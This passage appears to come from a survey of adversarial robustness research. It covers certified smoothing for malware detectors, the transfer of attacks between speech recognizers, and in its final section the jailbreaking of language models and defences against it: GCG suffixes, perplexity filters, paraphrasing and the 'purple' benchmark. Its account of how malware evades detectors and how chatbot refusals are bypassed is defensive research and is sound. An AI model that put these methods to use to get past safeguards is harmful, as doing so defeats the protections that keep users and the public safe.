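After Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened their antivirus model, a newly trained agent almost never evaded it, but a better agent might have. A certificate would rule out evasion by any agent limited to a stated set of changes. Randomized smoothing, the defence that Wu and colleagues found weak against stickers and eyeglass frames, is one way to get certificates for large image classifiers. Several groups have adapted it to Windows programs, where an attacker inserts and rewrites bytes instead of changing pixel brightness.

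### How noise gives a radius

Smoothing can use any classifier as its base. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of a picture, each with random noise added to every brightness value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

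A certificate requires an estimate of how clearly that label wins. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then 100,000 new ones to estimate how often the base classifier chooses it. They take a cautious estimate p, with at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If p is no more than one half, the method abstains. Otherwise, treating all the other labels as a single rival, the certified radius is

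R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. No change to the input with an l_2 distance below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the picture, so altering the picture moves the whole cloud by the same amount. It assumes only that the base classifier gives the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, here 99%. In the worst case, where the move reduces that share the most, the labels are divided by a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with 99% of the original cloud on the winning side. The boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.5, or one standard deviation, about 91%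 of the cloud is still on the winning side. The share falls to one half only when the move reaches 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An l_2 distance of 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.003, or three-quarters of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. RobustBench allows four steps per value for ImageNet. An attacker who concentrates the same distance in a single value can change it from 0 to 255. The noise has a typical l_2 length of 194, far larger than either change. Large pictures can remain recognisable under this noise because they show the same content in many pixels.

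Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, using a model that classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At radius 3 they reached 12%, with 44% of unaltered images classified correctly. Later work raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71%.

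In practice, the number of copies limits the radius, even though Φ⁻¹(p) in the formula grows without bound as p approaches 1. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ.

### Deleting bytes instead of adding noise

Adding noise of 0.07 to a byte does not produce a byte. Rounding the result wouldn't make the noise meaningful, because neighbouring byte values can encode unrelated or even opposite instructions, as 116 and 117 do for two conditional jumps. Files also differ in length, and if an attacker inserts one byte at the start, every later byte shifts by one place, so the two versions differ at almost every position.

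*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another. Inserting one byte anywhere in a file counts as a distance of one. The smoothing method deletes each byte with probability p_del and passes the remaining bytes to a MalConv model trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way. It repeats this many times and takes a vote over the classifications.

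Random deletion also protects against replacements and insertions. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes, and the method deletes the same random positions from the original file and the altered one. With probability p_del^r, all r replaced bytes are among the deletions. The two thinned files are then identical and get the same verdict. In the worst case, every other copy changes its vote in the attacker's favour. If a share μ of the original's copies looked malicious, the share for the altered file is at least

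μ − (1 − p_del^r)

This is the bound in Huang and colleagues' theorem, which covers any mixture of the three kinds of edit. Under a simple majority vote, the verdict is safe if the bound is at least one half.

With p_del = 0.995 and a unanimous vote, the verdict is safe as long as 0.995^r is at least one half, which is true for r up to 138 edits. If only 90% of the copies looked malicious, the radius would be 101. The limit is 138 even with a unanimous vote, because the vote does not show how MalConv would judge copies that still contain an altered byte. The only way to raise the limit under a majority vote is to delete more of the file.

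The table compares this limit, calculated from the theorem, with results on one of Huang and colleagues' two malware collections. MalConv's accuracy on that collection was 98.9% without smoothing.

| Share of bytes deleted | Largest possible radius | Median radius | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
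| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

Surprisingly, MalConv still classifies 96.5% of files correctly when 99.5% of their bytes are deleted. The median radii are close to the limit, so the votes are nearly unanimous for at least half of the files, and a better base classifier would barely increase the median. Accuracy fell more on the second collection, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

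Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the majority vote with a lower threshold for calling a file malicious. If 5% of the copies were enough, the limit at p_del = 0.995 would rise from 138 to 597 edits. With such skewed thresholds, they reached a median radius of 582 for malicious files without losing accuracy. Harmless files get weaker guarantees, but this matters less because attackers have little reason to make harmless files look malicious.

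### 128 bytes against 50,000

With p_del = 0.995 and a majority vote, RS-Del had a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. MalGuise may add up to 5% to a program's size, which for a one-megabyte file is 50,000 bytes, or about 390 times that radius. To certify 50,000 edits by majority vote, RS-Del would have to delete all but about 14 bytes of the file on average, which seems too little for any detector to work with.

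Huang and colleagues defend the smaller radius by comparing it with YARA, a widely used tool that recognises malware by fixed patterns. In a sample of programs, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches from one commercial set of YARA rules, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with fewer than 128 edits. The comparison is fair but limited, because an attacker facing RS-Del can make more than 128 edits.

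RS-Del may also help beyond its certified radius, though the evidence for this is empirical and the proof does not cover it. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them produced files well outside the certified region. The smoothed detector did better than the undefended one against four of the six. For one attack, which moves code around, it cut the success rate by 20 percentage points.

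### Letting pieces of a file vote

An attacker who appends a long block of bytes to a file makes a large change by edit distance but leaves the original parts unchanged. Chunk-based smoothing uses this by classifying pieces of the file separately and combining the predictions by vote. The idea comes from an image defence against adversarial patches.

DRSM, a detector built on MalConv, divides each file into a fixed number of pieces, such as 12, classifies each piece, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker overwrites one continuous stretch shorter than a piece, the change affects at most two pieces. A vote of nine to three for "malicious" could become seven to five, but the file would still be classified as malicious. Because DRSM uses no random sampling, its guarantee is certain rather than very likely. Huang and colleagues object that attacks on malware detectors often aren't confined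 to one continuous stretch.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, use chunks of a fixed size and extend the guarantee to insertions. A block of b bytes can affect at most Δ chunks of z bytes each, where

Δ = ⌈b/z⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up, and the extra one allows for a block that doesn't line up with the chunks. Overwriting a chunk can turn a "malicious" vote into a "harmless" one, which changes the margin by two. Inserting a chunk only adds a vote, so it changes the margin by one. A "malicious" verdict is therefore safe if the margin is at least 2Δ for overwriting, or Δ for insertion.

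A file slightly over a megabyte might have 2,000 chunks of 512 bytes, with 1,900 votes for "malicious" and 100 for "harmless". Adding 5% to the file's size affects at most 101 chunks, far below the margin of 1,800 votes. The verdict would still be "malicious" after inserting any single block of up to about 921,000 bytes, or 90% of the file's size.

The guarantee is much weaker when the changes are scattered. A two-byte edit can straddle two chunks and reduce the vote margin by four. In the same example, 451 such edits, totaling 902 bytes, would be enough to move the input outside the certified region. RS-Del's limit under a majority vote is 138 bytes, whether the edits are scattered or continuous.

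Inserting bytes in the middle of a file causes another problem because it pushes later bytes into different chunks. Gibert and colleagues pad each header and section of the program with zeros to a multiple of the chunk size, so that a change to one section doesn't shift the others. Bytes inserted inside a section would still shift the rest of that section.

With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, certified accuracy was 95.27% for insertions of 5% of the file's size, 85.57% for 50% and 43.06% for 90%. It fell to zero at 100%, because adding as many chunks as the file already had can offset even a unanimous vote. For overwriting, certified accuracy reached zero at 50%. Accuracy on unaltered test files was 96.06%, slightly below plain MalConv's 96.96%. All the files were at most one megabyte.

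Gibert and colleagues also tested detectors on 500 malicious files altered by an attack that combined several kinds of insertion. The chunk version raised MalConv's detection rate from 33.0% to 85.2%, but raised that of another network, MalConvGCT, only from 81.0% to 83.0%. RS-Del with MalConv detected 66.0%, but this isn't a fair test of RS-Del, because Gibert and colleagues deleted just 3% of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90%. At 3%, the theorem cannot certify even one edit.

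Larger insertions are a more serious problem. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can win the vote by adding about as much material as the file already contains. A Windows program still runs with a megabyte appended, so the attacker may have little reason not to.

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 detectors against attacks that changed anything from a few bytes to several megabytes. The table gives its robustness score for four networks, with and without smoothing. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the average detection rate over all attack sizes.

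| Base network | No smoothing | Random deletion | Fixed-size chunks | Fixed number of chunks, as in DRSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Smoothing helped the two weakest networks and hurt the other two. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the main attack, which inserts parts of harmless programs, filled many of the chunks with material that made them count as votes for "harmless". BBDnn reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it may have missed much of the inserted material.

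The smoothed detectors also had an easier test. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power, so the benchmark tested them only on files altered to fool other models. On the other hand, the benchmark's example chunk size is 32,768 bytes, and Gibert and colleagues generally found that larger chunks gave lower certified accuracy. Ponte and colleagues did not compute certified accuracy, which for RS-Del would have required about 4,000 random copies of each file. The scores therefore don't contradict the theorems, but they show that a detector with a certificate can be easier to fool than the same network without one.

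### Smoothing the feature list

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing after feature extraction. It describes each program by 2,381 numbers from EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows files, and sorts these into groups of about 50 related features. The method makes 50 copies of this feature list. In each copy, it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. The prediction is the most common label among the copies, and the certificate comes from a statistical lower limit on that label's share.

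Adding noise makes more sense for feature lists than for bytes, because many of the features are counts or proportions. But the certificate covers a distance between feature lists, and a small edit to the file may change the list a lot. For example, EMBER's features include the share of each byte value in the file. Appending a megabyte of one repeated byte to a one-megabyte program halves the shares of all the other values, so hundreds of features can change at once.

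Setting only 20% of the groups to zero also gives little protection in the worst case, because if an attacker changes a single group, four out of five copies still contain the change. By the reasoning behind RS-Del, a majority vote is safe only if more than half of the copies have lost the changed group. Deletion alone therefore can't certify the verdict against an arbitrary change to even one group, so any guarantee has to rely on the noise or on further assumptions about the change.

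### Detectors that additions cannot fool

The theorem of Gimenez and colleagues holds for any number of edits, but it requires a monotonic detector, like the decision trees tested on PDFs, and features whose values the attacker can only increase. To meet the second condition, they chose 40 features by hand, including the number of sections in a program and the number of system functions it imports.

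They tested the detectors with eight attacks on 200 malicious files. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The table's last column gives the share of files that no attack disguised successfully.

| Features | Model | AUC | Resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
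| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic network | 87.4% | 71.5% |

With the 40 features, the monotonicity needed for the proof lowered AUC by about 21 points for the network and 16 for the trees. The ordinary versions had already resisted nearly all the attacks, so most of the measured protection came from the choice of features. The monotonic versions add protection against attacks that nobody has tried, as long as those attacks cannot lower a feature's value.

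That condition fails in the EMBER experiments, because an attacker can lower the share of one byte value by adding other bytes. A monotonic network trained on such features therefore has no guarantee, and the one tested resisted fewer attacks than the ordinary network.

The condition may fail for the 40 features too. Gimenez and colleagues chose them on the assumption that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code, but the person who wrote the malware does. Packing, a common way to compress or disguise a program, can hide part of its content, which could lower some of the counts.

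A second theorem in the paper states the converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably transformed features. The proof builds the transformation by ranking feature lists according to the robust detector's output. It therefore shows that monotonic detectors need not be inaccurate in principle, but it doesn't help to find a robust detector, because the construction requires one.

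Gimenez and colleagues try to learn the transformation from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces calls to one file-opening function with calls to an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. A monotonic detector can safely use the sum. Their system, ERDALT, looks for such combinations and reached an AUC of 93.0% while resisting 96.0% of the attacks. Its proof applies only if the training examples include every kind of change the attacker can make to the features, so Gimenez and colleagues describe the system as empirically robust and not certified.

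### Whether certified models are secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may amount to "security theater". They worry that people who hear of a guarantee will expect more than the theorem provides and may neglect other protection, though they don't dispute the theorems themselves.

Their point that wrong answers can also be certified applies to chunk voting. An attacker could append 3,000 harmless-looking chunks to the example file with 1,900 malicious votes and 100 harmless ones. The new file would have 3,100 harmless votes, and the same counting rule would certify the wrong verdict against further insertions of about 600 kilobytes. A user who saw only the certificate would have no reason to suspect the file.

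Certificates can also help the attacker. An attacker who knows that no successful change exists within a certain radius can search only outside it. With chunk voting, an attacker could use the margin to estimate roughly how much material to add. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information a defender can act on.

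The best reply, which Cullen and colleagues discuss, is that a partial improvement still makes a model more secure. This is a strong argument when an attacker's changes stay within the certified set, because a better search method can't help the attacker there. Another reply is that certificates are still tools for specialists, who can be expected to read the conditions. Cullen and colleagues answer that specialists also have to explain the limits to others, and that calling something a guarantee encourages complacency. This is plausible, but they don't measure how users of certified models behave.

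The value of a partial improvement depends on how much an attacker must change to leave the certified region. For RS-Del with a majority vote, 139 edits are enough, which is very few for a one-megabyte program. Chunk voting can force the attacker to add nearly as much material as the file already contains. That would be a serious obstacle if a mail server rejected large attachments and the malware was already close to the limit, but a minor one if the attacker could send a file of any size.

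## Speech recognition: whether one attack fools many models

An attacker who can't inspect a model can train or download a substitute, alter an input until it fools the substitute, and submit that input to the real target. This works only if attacks transfer between models. Attacks on image classifiers often do, even between networks with different designs and training data, so keeping a classifier secret gives it little protection. Attacks that altered malware to evade detectors transferred much less reliably. For speech recognizers, whether attacks transfer changed between 2020 and 2026, as engineers changed how they train them.

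### From a recording to a sentence

Image classifiers usually work directly on pixels, but a typical speech recognizer of 2020 worked in several stages. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes these stages of automatic speech recognition (ASR). The recognizer filtered out silence and high frequencies, cut the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, and computed a list of features for each frame. These features measured the frame's energy at different frequencies, on a scale that imitates human hearing. Experts designed this calculation by hand instead of having the network learn it from data.

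A neural network then gives every character a probability in every frame. Many recognizers used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames. The word "lock" might come out as "ll-oo-cck", depending on how fast the person speaks. A decoder merges the repeated letters, drops the blanks (shown here as hyphens) and searches for a likely sequence of words.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack has to produce an output the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, a targeted attacker chooses from nine wrong classes, but there are about 10²⁶ possible five-word English phrases, according to *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022). A five-second recording also has at least 250 frames, and the alteration has to produce the right characters in the right order across them.

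### Identical training, no transfer

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer, on the same audiobook recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values. They made 17,243 altered versions of 98 recordings that all nine copies transcribed correctly. Each altered version made one copy output a chosen phrase, such as "open the door".

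None of the 17,243 recordings produced the chosen phrase on another copy, and the phrase wasn't among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts either. The researchers then trained nine more copies that shared the random seed as well, and got the same result. To check whether the result depended on the attack, they repeated the test with PGD. It produced almost 240,000 recordings that the attacked copy transcribed as the chosen phrase with over 90% confidence, but none of them transferred.

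Some attacks did transfer when the goal was much easier. For each recording, the researchers targeted the transcript that the model ranked second most likely. Such an attack might turn "Mary had a little lamb" into "Mary belittled a lamb". Of these attacks, 6.5% of the quieter alterations and 40% of the louder ones transferred. When the target was the third most likely transcript, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

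Abdullah and colleagues argue that attacks fail to transfer between speech recognizers because of the graphics processors used for training. These chips introduce small random differences into the calculations, so two training runs with the same seed still produce different models. But attacks do transfer between image classifiers, which engineers train on the same chips. The randomness can explain why two speech recognizers differ, but not why that difference prevents transfer for speech and not for images.

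The researchers concluded that speech defences should have different priorities from image defences. Attackers rarely have the parameters of a commercial assistant such as Alexa, and without transfer they can't develop the attack on a substitute model instead. Defenders should therefore worry more about signal-processing attacks, which exploit differences between human hearing and the way recognizers calculate features from audio. For example, an attacker can distort a command until it sounds like noise to a person while its features stay nearly the same. These attacks did transfer, because different recognizers calculate similar features. They needed fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds. Adversarial training may not help against them, because the network receives almost the same features from an attacked recording as from an ordinary one.

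Abdullah and colleagues allowed for one exception. An earlier attack had transferred from Kaldi, an open-source recognizer, to iFlytek, a commercial service. They suspected that iFlytek was a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model, and that fine-tuning had changed it too little to stop the attack.

### The case for transfer in 2021

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) disputed the main result soon afterwards in a survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They used the same basic attack on DeepSpeech, but simulated noise and filtering while computing the alteration so that it would survive distortion. They hid ten phrases in two-second song clips, and five transferred to other recognizers. For "where is my car", 141 clips fooled the original version of DeepSpeech. Of these, 140 also worked on two later versions and 120 worked on Microsoft's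 commercial service.

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks fail to transfer because they exploit patterns specific to one model. An attack could make DeepSpeech output "weather" from about 120 milliseconds of sound, which is too short for anyone to say the word. Alterations that stretched the word to a more natural length seemed to transfer better.

Their attack was also loud. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the original sound with that of the added sound, and every 10 decibels (dB) is a factor of ten. The ratio here was between about 4 and 12 dB, so the added sound had between 6% and 41% of the song's energy. Chen and colleagues also counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in the top five or ten transcripts. This lenient scoring can't explain the whole disagreement, since Abdullah and colleagues had also checked the top ten and found nothing, but the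 volume might. A loud, speech-like alteration is close to playing the command quietly over music, which a good recognizer ought to pick up. That could be why 87 of 92 clips for "turn off the light" worked on Microsoft's service while none worked on the later versions of DeepSpeech.

### Detecting attacks by disturbing them

If most alterations are fragile, a defender can look for them by disturbing the recording. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation such as filtering, and flags the recording as an attack if the two transcripts differ too much.

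Similar defences for images had failed against attackers who knew about them, because the attackers could search for a change that survived the transformation. Hussain and colleagues gave their attacker the same advantage. With t as the chosen phrase and g as the transformation, the attacker minimises

L(x + δ, t) + L(g(x + δ), t)

so that both transcripts match the phrase and therefore each other. The table shows how five transformations held up on 100 recordings. The changes are on a scale where sound values run from −32,768 to 32,767, and an attack on the undefended recognizer needed a change of only 81.

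| Transformation | Detection accuracy, changes of up to 500 | Average change that defeated the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 50% | 92 |
| Rounding to fewer levels | 50% | 215 |
| Lowering the sampling rate and restoring it | 50% | 342 |
| Linear predictive coding | 86% | 2,167 |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 95.5% | 2,461 |

Detection using the three simple transformations was no better than guessing, so they failed much as they had for images. The other two transformations rebuild the recording from a compact description of speech. Linear predictive coding describes the sound with a model of the human vocal tract, and a mel spectrogram keeps the energy at frequencies that matter to the ear. An alteration survives these two transformations only if it changes something that listeners are likely to notice. The added noise that defeated them peaked at about a sixth or a seventh of the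 peak of the speech, far above the background noise of a quiet room.

The image result therefore carried over for only some transformations. Hussain and colleagues think speech helps the defender because the attacker has to match the chosen phrase at every time step in both versions of the recording. For an image, both versions only have to receive the same wrong class. However, they ran this test only with targeted attacks on DeepSpeech, and a better search might find quieter alterations. Untargeted alterations were harder to detect even when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Detection accuracy was 83% to 92% against them, compared with at least 95% against targeted ones.

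### Recognizers that learn from unlabelled speech

By 2022 many of the best recognizers started with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting hidden parts of the audio. Engineers then fine-tune the network on transcribed speech. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, two well-known examples, take in the raw sound wave instead of hand-designed features and use a transformer instead of a recurrent network.

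Olivier and colleagues, who included Abdullah, altered 85 short recordings to make both Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT transcribe each one as an unrelated sentence of similar length. The added noise had about a thousandth of the energy of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB). They then tested the altered recordings on 12 other models.

| Pretraining of the attacked model | Models | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
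|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on the same sources as the substitutes | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, partly or wholly on other recordings | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

These percentages are shares of words, so a targeted success of 81% means that roughly four in five words matched the chosen sentence, not that 81% of the recordings produced it in full. Abdullah and colleagues counted only complete matches in 2020, but even allowing for that difference, 81% is very far from their result.

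The newer models differed from DeepSpeech in several ways, so Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without pretraining. Their versions without it were less accurate, which could have distorted the comparison. They therefore included a pretrained model they had fine-tuned on only ten hours of transcribed speech. This model and one of the same size without pretraining each got about 11% of words wrong. An attack made on a larger pretrained model had a character-level success rate of 43% against the smaller pretrained model and 11% against the model without pretraining. Two unrelated sentences share 15% to 20% of their characters by this measure, so the attack failed against the model without pretraining.

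For an attack to transfer, both the substitute model and the target need the pretraining. Attacks made on a model without it succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time against pretrained models. To make attacks transfer, Olivier and colleagues also had to randomly switch off parts of the substitute network while computing the alteration, which made the attack slower on the substitute. The same technique was not enough against models without pretraining.

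They also tested, for both images and speech, whether more precise goals make transfer harder. On CIFAR-10, they required attacks to control the model's most likely class, then also its second, third and so on. When attacks had to control only the most likely class, over 30% transferred. As more classes were added, the rate fell to about 10%, which they regard as chance, though the attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the model they were made for. For speech, they made the goal easier by requiring only that the transcript begin with the word "But". An average of 18% of these attacks transferred across five small recognizers without self-supervised pretraining.

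Olivier and colleagues argue that an attacker with a precise goal has to rely on many features at once, so the attack transfers only if the other model uses most of the same ones. Speech is full of redundant clues, so two networks trained only to transcribe can learn different sets. Networks pretrained to predict the sound itself need nearly all of the clues, so the sets they learn should overlap more. This explanation fits the experiments, but the overlap was not measured directly.

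### Public models and their descendants

Many organisations now fine-tune a public recognizer such as OpenAI's Whisper and keep the result private. Abdullah and colleagues suspected in 2020 that this case was an exception. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four public models fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker had the public model, never queried the private one, and aimed only to make the transcript wrong.

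The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so extra words can push it above 100%. The attack raised the average error rate of the fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. It produced an average of about 136% on the public models themselves, so fine-tuning gave some protection, but not enough to leave a usable transcript. Models fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech were still vulnerable.

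Ordinary adversarial training during fine-tuning reduced the error rate under attack to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues also trained on alterations computed against the public model, since those are the ones this attacker will use. In addition, they kept the network's internal response to an altered recording close to the public model's response to the original. Their full method reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8%, while the error rate on unaltered speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker who knew the method could apply it to their own data and compute alterations against the resulting copy, which brought the error rate back up to between 37% and 49% in the Polish and Portuguese tests. Nafez and colleagues also report that defences that process the audio before transcription often fail against transferred attacks.

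Transfer between unrelated models can still be weak. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on live speech that uses a language model to predict the speaker's next words and generates three seconds of noise to match them. When developed against Wav2Vec2, the attack raised that model's error rate from 2% to as much as 35.6%, and HuBERT's to 19%. The error rate of the smallest Whisper model tested stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%.

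Xie and colleagues suggest several reasons, though they didn't test them separately. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of labelled audio, takes in a spectrogram instead of the raw wave, and writes its transcript one piece at a time, so it can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged one. But Whisper is not generally robust. In Nafez and colleagues' tests, attacks made on the public version of Whisper made the fine-tuned versions much less accurate. Those attacks were stronger than noise generated in real time because they could use everything the speaker said to alter the whole recording.

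### How much was due to speech

Abdullah and colleagues attributed the lack of transfer to "some inherent property" of speech recognizers. That now looks wrong as a claim about speech recognition in general. Olivier and colleagues kept the language, task and network design the same, and found that pretraining alone determined whether an attack failed or partly worked. The finding of zero transfer in 2020 was largely specific to DeepSpeech and the attacks of the time.

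Part of the difficulty comes from the task. A recognizer can output far more sentences than a classifier has classes, which makes it hard to force a chosen sentence. The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that image attacks would transfer just as badly if they had to be equally precise. Whether an attacker with a substitute model can still succeed depends largely on how engineers train the models. The studies use different noise levels and measures of success, so we can't calculate from them how much the task and the training each contribute.

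The advice to worry less about attackers with a substitute model was reasonable for a company that trained its own recognizer from scratch and kept it secret, but it is poor advice for a company that fine-tunes a public model, at least if a ruined transcript would do harm. The 2026 experiments did not test whether an attacker can make a fine-tuned model output a chosen command, such as one telling a voice assistant to unlock a door.

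## Language models: defences taken over from image classifiers

A chatbot can give many acceptable replies to the same message, whereas a speech recognizer has only one correct transcript. Developers train the chatbot's language model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that makes the model comply anyway. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for an honest user. Many of the first defences against these attacks came from image classification.

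### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. The gradient still shows which direction would help the attack, but the model may react quite differently to a new token than it would to a small change in that direction. The attacker can't try every option, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens.

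Norm bounds, which limit how much an attacker can change an input, lose their purpose for jailbreaks. Tests of image classifiers need them because an attacker who replaced a picture of a cat with one of a dog would make "dog" the right answer. Rando and colleagues point out that a harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the input, so a jailbreak can use any text.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack succeeded. Early jailbreak experiments counted any reply without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, while later ones mostly ask another language model to judge. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. People also disagree, for example about whether a vague answer contains enough detail to help a criminal.

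In 2023, text attacks were too weak for their failure to show that a model was robust. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two published attacks on Vicuna, a small chatbot trained to avoid toxic replies, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were poor, they built test cases with known solutions. They ran huge numbers of token strings through GPT-2, an older model, until some produced a very unlikely word, then tested whether the attacks could find any string with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of the cases, or 30.6% when allowed ten times as many tokens.

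### Adding an image

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. An encoder in these models turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the numbers for the words. An attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels, so PGD works much as it does on an image classifier. PGD made all the tested models produce the chosen offensive words in every case, usually with small changes to the picture.

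The experimenters conjectured that a better text attack would have the same effect as the image attack. The image result alone couldn't establish this, because an image can feed the language model numbers that match no sequence of tokens, so a successful image may have no equivalent in text. This is a version of the inverse mapping problem. But a stronger text attack appeared the same year and worked on Vicuna.

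### Three kinds of defence from image research

The new attack, GCG, adds a string of about 20 tokens to a harmful request. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then tries them out. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) found that GCG raised Vicuna's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 79%. They tested GCG against the three main kinds of defence from image research: detection, preprocessing and adversarial training.

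Their detector used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

The perplexity is 10 if the model gives each token a probability of one in ten, and 10,000 if it gives each a probability of one in 10,000. GCG's strings are mostly gibberish, so a simple perplexity threshold caught practically all of them. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary prompts, and a stricter version that checked ten tokens at a time flagged about 9%.

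For preprocessing, the researchers had another model paraphrase each prompt, which usually removed the added string. Vicuna's compliance fell back to 5%, but the quality of its replies to ordinary prompts dropped by about 10%. Splitting words into unusually small tokens worked less well, reducing the attack's success rate to 52% and making Vicuna more likely to comply with harmful requests that carried no attack.

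Adversarial training didn't carry over to language models. Training an image classifier this way takes only a few gradient calculations per attack, but making one attack string for a language model could take hours. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on harmful prompts written by people, and the optimized attack still succeeded about 95% of the time.

Attackers who knew about a detection or preprocessing defence could usually get past it on image classifiers, but this was harder on language models. When the experimenters added low perplexity to GCG's objective, its strings could pass the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one. Giving perplexity more weight made the attack useless. The experimenters did defeat a paraphraser whose parameters they knew, by finding an input that made it reproduce an attack string exactly.

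Jain and colleagues found the simple defences surprisingly strong, but warned that better text optimizers might overcome them. They suggested that, in the meantime, attackers be limited by compute instead of by a norm, since GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more compute than image attacks.

### Banning one word

Such a defence may fail because it defines harm poorly or because it doesn't enforce a good definition. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, ruled out the first cause by defining a reply as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They fine-tuned three small models to avoid the word, using questions such as what colour red and blue make, and then added other defences. The table shows how often Vicuna avoided the word.

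| Defence | Ordinary questions | GCG strings made for the fine-tuned model | Attack adapted to the added defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 3.5% | no added defence |
| Fine-tuning and training on attack strings | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning and paraphrasing | 100% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuning and a perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
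| Fine-tuning and examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |

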